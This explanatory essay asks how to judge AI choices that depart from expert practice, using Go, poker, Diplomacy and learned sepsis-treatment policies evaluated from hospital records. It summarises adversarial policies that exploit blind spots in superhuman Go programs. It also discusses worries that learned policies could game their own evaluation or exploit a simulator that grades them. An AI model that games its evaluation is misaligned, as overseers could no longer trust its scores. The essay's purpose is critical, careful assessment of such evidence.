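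Players might have memorized what the programs do. To check, Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves still showed a similar rise in quality. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence with no precedent. It also rose when players replied to an opponent who had just left KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would no longer help.

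The study compares periods, so something else that changed around 2016 could have contributed. A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* makes that less likely. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Neither result fully rules out bias in KataGo's ratings. Professionals who train with such programs will tend to pick up their style, and a program with that style will then rate them more highly. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep increase since 2017 in how often such a program picks the same move as human players, but this agreement would appear whether the style was better or only shared. The best reason to think the style is better is still that programs with it beat professionals who lacked it.

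### Game 4 and the programs' blind spots

Three days after move 37, Lee was behind in the fourth game when he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones at move 78. He went on to win. Google put the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that the estimate did not reflect the mistake until around move 87. AlphaGo then played very poor moves until about move 101. No expert would have made these moves either, and an observer who had learned from game 2 to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have been wrong to trust them.

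Players on a Go forum argued soon afterwards, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, that a different reply would have left Lee worse off. If so, Lee's move was probably still his best option, but it won the game because AlphaGo made a mistake. One player suggested that AlphaGo had hardly analysed the wedge before Lee played it, because the policy network gave it such a low probability. The search formula shows how this could happen. Deep in a search, perhaps only 100 simulations pass through a given position. With the same constant as before, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of just 0.005, while a familiar move that has had 60 of those simulations still has a bonus of about 0.25, so the search will almost never try the unlikely move. AlphaGo could therefore find a strange move at the current position, where it searched most, and still overlook a strange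 reply several moves later. Another player doubted that more time at move 79 would have helped, because the danger lay too deep for AlphaGo to find.

In game 5, even DeepMind was unsure at first whether one of AlphaGo's early moves was a mistake. Hassabis wrote that it had looked like one "but could have been a creative and effective new move". Redmond compared AlphaGo's move 48 to the error in game 4. Hassabis also said that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early in the game, though it still won.

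*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reported a more serious weakness. It describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that are normally superhuman. The program did not play Go well, but won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. In one game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91% only 25 moves before it lost a large group of stones. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat superhuman Go programs consistently without a computer's help. The basic vulnerability remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the trick.

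Ordinary measures of strength had not revealed this. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, while no human has passed 3,900. By that scale, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. But such ratings come from games between programs, which have no particular tendency to exploit blind spots they share. The attack on KataGo worked on other superhuman programs without further training, so they shared at least one blind spot.

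That weakens KataGo's evaluation as evidence for move 37, though probably not by much. Its developer says that these programs are strongest in quiet positions, where many moves are playable and the player must judge which gives a slight long-term advantage, and weakest in sharp fights that require long, exact calculation. Move 37 was a quiet move, unlike Lee's move 78, which was part of a sharp fight. The known failures involve the capture of large groups, not slight misjudgments of shapes in the centre. An overseer who uses a program to evaluate a strange move should therefore ask how reliable the program is in that kind of position, as well as how strong it is overall.

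### Good lines with bad reputations

Experts sometimes avoid a line of play because mostly bad players choose it. Oversized bets, or overbets, had this reputation in poker, but the Libratus program made them. Noam Brown, who led the team that built Libratus, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that people typically bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Weak players also bet everything for no good reason, so strong players had long ignored overbetting.

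The value of an overbet depends on the rest of the player's policy. An opponent who calls a $100 bet into a $100 pot risks $100 to win $200, and breaks even if a third of such bets are bluffs. If the bet is $10,000, the opponent risks $10,000 to win $10,100, and breaks even only if almost half are bluffs. When the player bluffs in that proportion, calling and folding are equally good for the opponent. If the player never bluffs, every opponent will fold, and if the player bluffs much more often, anyone who calls will win large sums. The bets are the same size in all three cases, so a record of how overbets turned out for weak players could not show what a balanced strategy would earn.

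Libratus won even though its makers gave the professionals a log each evening of every hand it had held, including hands that would normally have stayed hidden. As in Go, winning overall does not prove that the overbets were responsible. Brown says that the professionals intended to use overbets more afterwards, and that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. This is better evidence that they work than a fashion in a game without stakes would be, because players who copy a losing bet lose money.

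In Diplomacy, an expert has seen the machine's approach work and still won't fully adopt it. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War and try to take territory from one another. In the variant called Gunboat, they may communicate only through their moves. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, a program for this variant. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes its training method, which penalized the program for straying too far from human play. The penalty made sense because DORA, an earlier program trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

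Even with this restraint, Diplodocus found openings that experienced players would avoid. Playing Germany, which traditionally relies on armies, it built mainly fleets and sent them against Scandinavia, leaving its western border open to France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on another of Meta's Diplomacy programs, told Dharna and colleagues that this was extremely effective. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they saw no threat in a Germany made of fleets. The opening's value depends on what the neighbours believe, and it could fall if French players learned to punish it. The value of a Go move depends much less on the opponent's beliefs.

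Zijlstra now fights harder for regions that are easy to defend and gives less priority to his home territory, as Diplodocus did. This helped him match the program's results for a long time in one tournament. But he still does not play its full German opening, although he suspects that he and other experienced players would do better on average with it, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done very well in. His refusal is therefore evidence about how much risk he will accept, not evidence that Diplodocus was wrong.

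## Can past records show whether a different choice would have worked better?

A Go program can test a disputed move by playing on from it hundreds of times, because losing a game harms no one. A hospital can't test an unfamiliar treatment that way, but it does have records of how patients fared under the treatments their doctors chose. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how a different policy would perform. Much of the medical research on it concerns sepsis, an extreme and often fatal response to infection. Intensive-care doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

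### Reweighting the records

Suppose that each patient needs only one decision. Let $s$ be the patient's recorded condition, $a$ the treatment, and $R$ the outcome, which is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Clinicians choose treatment $a$ with probability $\pi_b(a|s)$, and the new policy would choose it with probability $\pi_e(a|s)$. If a fraction $p(s)$ of patients have condition $s$, the records contain each combination of condition and treatment in the proportion $p(s)\,\pi_b(a|s)$. Under the new policy the proportion would be $p(s)\,\pi_e(a|s)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the importance weight,

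$$w=\frac{\pi_e(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}$$

A patient with a weight of 2 counts twice, because the new policy would produce twice as many such cases. The average of $wR$ over all $n$ patients is then an unbiased estimate of survival under the new policy, provided that clinicians sometimes do everything the new policy would do. This method is importance sampling. Most medical studies use the weighted version, which divides by the total weight instead of by $n$:

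$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weighted version is slightly biased in small samples, but it varies less and cannot produce an impossible answer such as 130% survival.

Here are invented records for 100 patients.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases (50) | 38 of 40 survive | 9 of 10 survive |
| Severe cases (50) | no patients | 30 of 50 survive |

Under the clinicians, 77% of patients survive. The alternative policy is to treat no one. Clinicians left 80% of mild patients untreated, so each of those 40 patients has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Every treated patient has a weight of 0, because the new policy would not have treated them. The weighted survival estimate is $(1.25\times 38)/(1.25\times 40)$, or 95%. Never treating appears to raise survival by 18 percentage points, but only because the clinicians treated every severe patient, so the estimate excludes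 them all.

The unweighted version of the estimator gives 47.5% for the same policy. It still divides by 100, which amounts to assuming that every severe patient would die. With complete records, the weights should average about 1. Here they average 0.5, a sign that half the relevant patients are missing.

Suppose instead that one severe patient had gone untreated. Clinicians would have made that choice 1 time in 50, so this patient gets a weight of 50, the same as the 40 untreated mild patients combined. The estimate is 97.5% if the patient survived and 47.5% if the patient died. Assuming that all untreated severe patients would survive, or that none would, gives the same two numbers without any data on such patients.

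The effective sample size measures this fragility. It is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an estimate of the same precision:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With the one untreated severe patient, the effective sample size is $100^2/2{,}562.5$, or about 4. Without that patient, it is 40. It is therefore about ten times larger when the records contain no evidence about half the patients. The effective sample size measures how precisely the estimate describes the patients who count toward it, but not whether they are the right patients. That depends on overlap, the extent to which the records contain cases in which experts did what the new policy proposes. In this example, overlap is good for mild cases and absent for severe ones.

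### Why evidence runs out where the policy disagrees

If a policy always copied the clinicians, every weight would be 1 and every patient would count fully. When the policy disagrees with the clinicians, the weights become unequal and the effective sample size falls. For single decisions with complete overlap, it is about $n/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues use to measure distance from expert practice. At a divergence of 10, 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 91.

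Sequences of decisions are much harder. The weight for a whole course of treatment is the product of the weights at each step,

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

The method is attractive because it doesn't require a model of the disease. The unknown probabilities that govern how a patient responds to treatment appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the patient's weight, so they cancel. But Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that if the new policy recommends exactly one treatment at each step, a single departure by the clinician reduces the patient's weight to zero. Sepsis studies commonly divide 72 hours into 18 four-hour steps. If clinicians agree with the policy 80% of the time at each step, they agree throughout in only 1.8% of full-length records. At 50%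 agreement, they do so in about 1 record in 262,000.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a later comment by much the same group, reported that data from 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of only a few dozen for one sepsis policy. It concluded that hospital records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, and less so for discovering new treatments. Discoveries are hard to establish from such records because the more original a policy is, the fewer patients' records provide evidence about it. The records are most likely to help where doctors already make different choices, as they did for the mild patients in the example.

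Training can also push a policy toward choices that the records don't cover. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The algorithm had no records of what happens to very sick patients without treatment, so it rated that option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

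In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) found that policies tended to score higher when less evidence supported their scores. They trained policies on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, using time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Each survival counted as 100 points and each death as 0, so a score can be read as a survival percentage. The clinicians scored 94.09. The candidate policies scored close to 100 when the effective sample size was small, and their scores fell as it rose.

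This is what chance would produce. If two patients carry nearly all the weight, and 94% of patients survive, then 88% of the time both will have survived and the policy will score about 100. A researcher who picks the highest score from many candidates will tend to pick a policy that almost no patients support. Sun and Tang guarded against this by requiring a minimum effective sample size when they chose policies on a validation set. Here are five of their 32 results on separate test data:

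| Score | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 96.88 | 91.58 to 99.89 | 2 |
| 97.58 | 94.03 to 99.39 | 26 |
| 97.08 | 95.39 to 98.58 | 214 |
| 94.12 | 92.16 to 95.70 | 341 |
| 94.12 | 92.43 to 95.60 | 431 |

The two policies with the most support in this table are indistinguishable from the clinicians, and the middle one looks better. In all, three of the 32 intervals lie wholly above 94.09. Chance alone would produce about one if every policy were exactly as good as the clinicians. So there may be a real improvement somewhere in this set, but the evidence is weak, and the intervals don't account for anything missing from the records.

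Shorter time steps give the policy more chances to differ from clinicians' choices, which lowers the effective sample size. On validation data, it reached only about 80 with 1-hour steps, but more than 350 with 8-hour steps. Long steps make the evidence look stronger partly because they merge decisions that clinicians made separately. Nearly all earlier sepsis studies used 4-hour steps. Sun and Tang found the best and most stable results with policies learned at 1 or 2 hours, as long as training used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour.

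The researchers also had to make two adjustments to keep the effective sample size from becoming too small. They scored a policy that follows the AI's recommendation 90% of the time and imitates the clinicians otherwise, and they capped the largest weights. Both adjustments are common, but the first means the score is for a slightly different policy from the one a hospital would use, and the second introduces some bias.

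### Filling the gaps with a model

Another approach is to use the records to train a model that predicts what would have happened under treatments the patients did not receive. In the invented example, mild patients' survival rate was 5 percentage points higher without treatment. A model might apply the same difference to severe patients and predict, with no support from the records, that 65% of them would survive untreated. It would then estimate an overall survival rate of 80% if no one were treated, still above the clinicians' 77%.

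A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat V(s_i)+w_i\big(R_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat Q$ is the predicted outcome of the treatment the patient actually received, and $\hat V$ is the predicted outcome under the new policy. The name comes from a useful property. With enough data and overlap, the estimate is right if either the model or the estimated treatment probabilities are right. But where overlap is missing, the weights are zero and the correction disappears, so the estimator returns the model's guess.

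| Estimator | Survival if nobody is treated | How it handles severe patients |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 47.5% | In effect, counts them all as deaths |
| Weighted importance sampling | 95% | Ignores them |
| Model-based | 80% | Extrapolates from mild patients |
| Doubly robust | 80% | Repeats the model's guess |

Gottesman and colleagues saw the same thing in real data in 2018. They learned a policy from the records of 19,275 sepsis patients, of whom 21% died, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted for delay. On that scale, the clinicians' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. For that to be true, every patient would have to survive and leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time.

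The unweighted estimators were no better. Their results varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible −100 to +100. A weighted doubly robust estimator rated the learned policy somewhat above the clinicians, but this advantage disappeared with a weighted estimator that did not use the model. The researchers point out that the model's overly optimistic estimates carry over into the doubly robust result.

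Using one model both to choose treatments and to grade them makes this worse. *EHR-MPC* (2026) describes a system that plans sepsis treatment by simulating each patient's future, and acknowledges that such a planner might score well by exploiting the simulator that also evaluates it. A partial defence is to train separate models for the two jobs. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluated treatments with three models that had not helped to select them, each trained from a different random starting point. This reduces errors peculiar to one model but does not remove errors that come from the records, because all the models learn from the same hospital data.

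### Different treatments with the same score

Even when the estimates look reasonable, they may not distinguish between policies. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) started from a standard sepsis algorithm trained on records of 7,956 patients and changed one defensible design choice at a time. Changing the time steps from 1 hour to 4 hours made the policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often. Swapping one common type of neural network for another made it recommend fluids much more often, though there was no medical or statistical reason to prefer either network.

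Then they changed only the random numbers that start the training. The resulting policies used vasopressors in noticeably different ways but had similar estimated values. The policies may be equally good, or the evaluation may be too imprecise to tell them apart. In either case, a researcher who had trained only one policy would have reported its doses as optimal.

Gottesman and colleagues had found similar instability in a simpler method that sorts patients into 100 groups and learns a treatment for each. When they repeated the sorting from a different random start, the new policy matched the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. When an algorithm's recommendations vary this much between runs, their differences from doctors' choices are weak evidence that the doctors are wrong.

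Lu and colleagues also compared rewards. Policies trained on long-term outcomes, such as survival time, were more aggressive than those trained on immediate changes in prognosis, and varied more between restarts. Long-term survival is closer to the true objective, but it gives the algorithm much less information about any single decision. The policies were therefore least reproducible when trained for long-term gains, which would be the best justification for departing from expert practice.

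The researchers suggest looking for recommendations that persist across all the reasonable settings. Doctors could then examine those few, and epidemiologists could estimate their effects with more stable methods. This seems a better use of the records than trying to prove a whole policy superior. But it would miss an error that all the settings share. For the least sick patients, two versions of the algorithm were each 5 to 7 times more likely than physicians to give vasopressors. Lu and colleagues suspect that neither had adjusted properly for how sick patients were.

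### Causes missing from the records

Confounding distorts a comparison when something missing from the analysis affected both the experts' choice and the outcome. Suppose nobody had recorded severity in the invented example. The records would show that 38 of 40 untreated patients survived (95%), compared with 39 of 60 treated patients (65%). Treatment would look deadly, but the survival rates differ mainly because doctors treated the sickest patients.

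Losing that column also hides the lack of overlap. Clinicians now appear to leave 40% of all patients untreated, so each untreated patient has a weight of 2.5. The weights average exactly 1, the effective sample size is 40, and the estimate for never treating is still 95%. The earlier warning sign is gone, and no statistic computed from these records would reveal the lack of overlap.

In a less obvious example, Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of the algorithm's inputs, and the resulting policy recommended vasopressors at every step. Patients who have already had a lot of treatment are less likely to be given further drugs, and more likely to do badly. Without that history in the inputs, these patients seem to do worse because they receive no further drugs, so the algorithm estimates that more drugs help. Three earlier sepsis studies of the same kind had made the same omission, which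 they could have avoided because the hospital had recorded the doses.

Other causes are not recorded in the database. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says that doctors in the MIMIC-III records probably used information that the records lack. For example, a doctor may stop vasopressors because the family has chosen comfort care. Unless the records show that decision, stopping the drug will seem to have caused the death. Sepsis studies try to exclude palliative patients, but they can exclude only those identified in the records.

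Testing a policy on new records does not necessarily solve this. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tested two learned systems, MedDT and HCT-RL, on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, without retraining them. In one audit, MedDT had a sensitivity of 0.10, ten times that of HCT-RL. The study attributes the gap to MedDT's reliance on correlations with doctors' past actions, and warns that this reliance becomes more dangerous as patients differ more from those in training. Such an audit is useful for finding a fragile system, but a more stable recommendation is not necessarily a better one. Both databases also come from the same Boston hospital, so an unrecorded habit of its doctors could affect both.

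Medical statisticians can detect some of these problems with a standard check called covariate balance. Correct weights should make patients who received different treatments look alike on average in age, blood pressure and everything else on record. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the usual sepsis data, with 25 possible combinations of doses and up to 18 steps. On test data, weighting improved the balance for only the first two steps. When they considered fluids alone, with five possible doses, weighting improved it for only the first four.

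Spear and colleagues show that two common ways of limiting large weights made the balance look better throughout without actually improving it. One of them, clipping, sets a maximum weight. Over a long sequence, nearly every patient's weight exceeds the maximum, so all patients end up with the same weight and the weighted comparison is the same as the unweighted one. A reader who saw only the clipped result could think the method had passed when it had stopped working.

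Spear and colleagues conclude that either the existing studies have a high risk of bias or the check does not work over long sequences. The check may be at fault, because their derivation treats a patient's later condition as unaffected by earlier treatment. If the drugs have any effect, two groups that received different doses for eight hours should differ by then, even with perfect weights. The early steps are therefore more informative than the late ones. Passing the check would not rule out confounding either, because weights based on recorded features can balance those features perfectly and still leave an unrecorded one unbalanced.

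### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

The records cannot rule out a missing cause, so a sensitivity analysis estimates how much one would have to matter to reverse the result. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024) let the true probability of each next state differ from the one in the records by a factor of up to $\Lambda \geq 1$ in either direction. They then compute the best and worst values the policy could have. Setting $\Lambda$ to 1 assumes there is no hidden cause, and the two values coincide.

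In the invented example, mild patients survive 95% of the time without treatment, according to the weighted estimate, and 94% of the time under the clinicians' mixture of choices. With only survival and death as possible outcomes, the worst case for never treating them is

$$1-0.05\,\Lambda$$

as long as $\Lambda$ is not very large. At a $\Lambda$ of 1.2, this equals the clinicians' 94%, so a hidden cause that raised the death rate from 5% to just over 6% would reverse the result. At a $\Lambda$ of 2, survival could be anywhere from 90% to 97.5%.

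A hidden cause of that size is easy to imagine. Perhaps the ten mild patients whom doctors chose to treat looked worse in some way that nobody wrote down, and only seven would have survived untreated. Then 45 of the 50 mild patients, or 90%, would have survived if nobody had been treated. In that case, treatment saved two of the ten, even though the records make it look slightly harmful.

Choosing a realistic value of $\Lambda$ requires judgment because the data do not determine it. One rough guide is to leave a recorded cause, such as severity, out of the analysis and see how far the estimate moves. If a hidden cause much weaker than the omitted one would reverse the claimed improvement, the claim is not convincing.

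Bennett and colleagues assume that hidden causes do not carry over from one step to the next. They cite earlier work showing that if a hidden cause persists, its effect on the estimated value can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A family's decision about comfort care and a patient's unrecorded frailty both persist, so bounds computed under this assumption may be too narrow for the cases that matter most in intensive care.

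### Checks to demand from a study

A study that uses only past records to claim an improvement on expert practice should report the effective sample size next to every estimate, along with the largest share of the total weight given to any one patient. In the invented example, one untreated severe patient had half the total weight. The study should also report how it capped or adjusted the weights, and how the estimate changes under a different cap.

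An evaluation based on past records should show overlap separately for different kinds of patient, especially the sickest and those for whom the policy departs furthest from practice, because an average can hide groups with no overlap at all. For each important recommendation, it should report how many similar patients received that treatment. If none did, the evaluation has either used a model to estimate those patients' outcomes or left them out.

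Simple policies that no doctor would follow make a good test of the evaluation method. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records, covering ten policies, nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients. One of the rewards used NEWS2, a warning score that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients. On that reward, where higher is better, the clinicians' actual result was −4.39, but weighted importance sampling gave −3.84 to a policy that picked doses at random. If a method scores random doses above trained doctors, a high score for a learned policy is very weak evidence that the policy is better. A policy of giving no drugs also belongs in the comparison, and became an issue for the AI Clinician.

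Several estimators should agree before anyone trusts the result. On the same reward, the doubly robust estimator placed all ten policies above the clinicians. It scored giving every patient the maximum dose of both drugs at −0.19. Luo and colleagues call the method doubly "unrobust" here because both of the estimates it combines were wrong. The estimated treatment probabilities tended to be least accurate when they were small, and small probabilities produce the largest weights. If clinicians choose a treatment 2% of the time and the model estimates 1%, each patient who received it gets twice the correct weight. Recalibrating the probabilities is a common remedy, but here it made the largest weights even larger.

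The same experiments gave a more promising result for patients whose risk was falling quickly but erratically. For them, a cautious learning method called conservative Q-learning beat a model that imitated doctors on nearly all the measures. It also matched the doctors' choices slightly better than the imitator did. With weighted importance sampling, it scored −1.9, compared with −3.01 for the imitator and −3.41 for the clinicians. Luo and colleagues examined 12 such subgroups, so one could look good by luck, and doctors cannot know in advance whose risk will fall. Still, when a modest departure from practice holds up on several measures, records can support it well enough to justify a careful trial.

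## Was the AI Clinician right about fluids and vasopressors?

In 2018, a team led from Imperial College London introduced the AI Clinician, a system that had learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis. On average, it recommended more vasopressor and less intravenous fluid than doctors had given, and its developers estimated that patients would do better if doctors followed its advice. No published trial has treated patients on that advice. But three large randomized trials have since compared giving less fluid with giving more, and in two of them the patients given less fluid also got vasopressors earlier. None found a difference in survival. If the AI Clinician made a discovery, it is probably about which patients to treat this way, because treating everyone this way does not seem to save lives.

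Sepsis widens the blood vessels, so blood no longer fills them properly and blood pressure can fall too low to supply the organs. Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*, explain that fluids refill the vessels, while vasopressors narrow them and make the heart contract more strongly. But extra fluid can collect in the lungs and impair clotting, and vasopressors can deprive tissues of blood, strain the heart or disturb its rhythm. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) note that guidelines weakly recommend at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.4 liters for someone who weighs 80 kg. The guidelines do not specify when to start vasopressors.

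### How the system learned its policy

The developers took 17,083 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. An algorithm grouped similar patient conditions into 750 states. The developers divided vasopressor and fluid doses into five levels each, starting with none, which gave 25 possible combinations, or actions.

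Next, they counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. The only reward came at the end of the record. It was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the share of such patients who moved to state $s'$, $R(s')$ is any reward on arrival there, and $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from there with the best actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99. The AI Clinician recommends the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

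To keep the advice close to real practice, the developers excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times, but five is still a small sample. If a fifth of the patients in some state will die with or without a treatment, there is a 33% chance that all five patients who received it survived, which would make the treatment look perfect. An algorithm that chooses among several rarely used treatments will often find one with a lucky record. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) compared a learned sepsis policy's simulated patients with the real hospital records. They found that the policy tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, which small samples may explain. The model also predicted that patients would be discharged without first coming off vasopressors, which is clinically implausible.

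The developers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, each from a different random 80% of the MIMIC-III data. They tested each version on the remaining 20% and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit. Then they tested it on 79,073 stays from 128 other intensive-care units in a database owned by Philips. In those records, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time. When the doctors' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in 75% of cases. Doctors gave more fluid than the AI Clinician recommended about as often as they gave less, though their average dose was higher than the recommended average.

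On the Philips data, the AI policy scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. The AI's score is suspiciously close to the maximum. A survivor's 100 points shrink by 1% with each step of delay, so a survivor with a full 18-step record scores $100\times0.99^{17}$, or 84.3 points, and one with a 14-step record scores 87.8. The middle half of the AI policy's estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7, about what the method would give if every heavily weighted patient had survived, whereas 16.4% of the patients in the database died in hospital. Either the AI policy would have prevented nearly all deaths from sepsis, or the estimate relied on patients who were going to survive anyway. *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the team's later registry entry at Imperial College London for a follow-up study, estimates a much smaller benefit, that the system could reduce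 deaths by 10% in relative terms.

The developers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI's recommendation and rose as the doses diverged. A policy of never giving vasopressors would probably show much the same pattern, because the patients who received none would be the least sick.

Imperial College London's 2018 announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the AI matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. Patient records cannot show this directly, because they contain no outcomes for treatments the patients did not receive.

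### The critics and the reply

In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a long list of objections in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied the next month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the system before they had its code. They used their own model, with one-hour steps, on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment for many hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. Komorowski and colleagues called this example cherry-picked and said that a different model on different patients could not show whether their results were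 reproducible. They were right, and restricting the data to patients who received both treatments also removes much of the evidence about when to start either one, which is a large part of what the AI Clinician was supposed to learn. But most of the objections concern the published method and do not depend on the reproduction.

**A policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions.** Jeter and colleagues asked how it could be better, on average, not to treat patients with sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this policy's score covers only the healthiest patients, as in the earlier invented example of treating no one. They argued that the AI policy did not benefit from the same bias, because the bias would have led it to recommend no treatment, and it instead recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

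Their explanation of the no-drug score is almost certainly correct, but it does not help their case much, because it means that the method they used to show that the AI was better than doctors could also rate an obviously dangerous policy above doctors. The AI policy is clearly different from the no-drug policy. However, the bias depends on which patients drop out of the estimate, and patients can drop out because they received too little of a drug as well as too much.

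**The hard cases hardly counted.** Importance sampling gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have done. For the evaluation, the developers assumed that the AI would take its preferred action 99% of the time and split the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. Other things being equal, one step on which the doctor chose differently therefore reduced a patient's weight by a factor of

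$$\frac{0.99}{0.01/24}=2{,}376$$

compared with a step on which they agreed. Jeter and colleagues argue that very sick patients who died despite good care counted fully against the doctors but barely affected the AI's score. They also claim that the AI could learn to game the evaluation by acting differently from doctors in difficult cases.

That last claim is mostly wrong. The AI learned from counts of what happened to patients, and the developers used importance sampling only afterwards, to grade the finished policies and choose one of the 500. The choice could still have favored a policy whose score left out hard cases. Komorowski and colleagues replied that a disagreement removes a case from the evidence whether the doctor or the AI was right, and that nothing indicated a preference for the least sick patients. But a fair comparison also requires that, among patients in the same state,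 those whose doctors agreed with the AI were no healthier, in ways the records missed, than those whose doctors disagreed, and nobody has shown this.

Komorowski and colleagues also offered evidence that the AI's advice was not unusual. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had taken it 5% of the time or less. The 5% threshold is also low. The training data had 13,666 stays of about 14 steps each, so an average state contains about 260 steps, and 5% of those is 13. If a fifth of such patients die, the death rate measured among 13 of them has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Doctors had tried most of the recommended treatments, but often not enough times to show which worked best.

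**The AI Clinician was not rewarded for controlling blood pressure.** Doctors usually try to keep mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, at 65 mm Hg or above. Jeter and colleagues argued that an AI rewarded only for survival could not learn the link between low pressure and the need for treatment, and might give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients. They cited trials in which different pressure targets did not change mortality, and others in which a short-term measure improved but survival worsened.

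The developers have the better argument about which objective to use. Blood pressure is a proxy, and rewarding it could produce a policy that improves blood pressure at the patient's expense. The AI also had blood pressure among its 48 variables, so it could in principle learn when pressure mattered. But one outcome had to guide as many as 18 decisions, and learning from a single outcome was also a difficulty with the long-term rewards that Lu and colleagues tested. There may not have been enough data to learn from the developers' reward.

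The developers divided each patient's data into four-hour steps, which is a long time in intensive care because vasopressors work almost at once. A patient's pressure can plummet, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover, all within one step. The developers averaged repeated pressure readings over each step but used the maximum vasopressor dose. Suppose a patient's pressure is 50 for an hour and then, after treatment, 80 for three hours. The average is 72.5, so the data show a patient with acceptable pressure who received a vasopressor and did well. An algorithm could learn from enough such cases to give vasopressors to people who do not need them.

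Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour steps are "quite coarse" and called them an initial compromise with the available data. This objection is probably the most important, because the error would push the AI toward more vasopressor, which is how its recommendations differed from doctors' treatment. It also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that longer steps made a similar algorithm recommend vasopressors more often.

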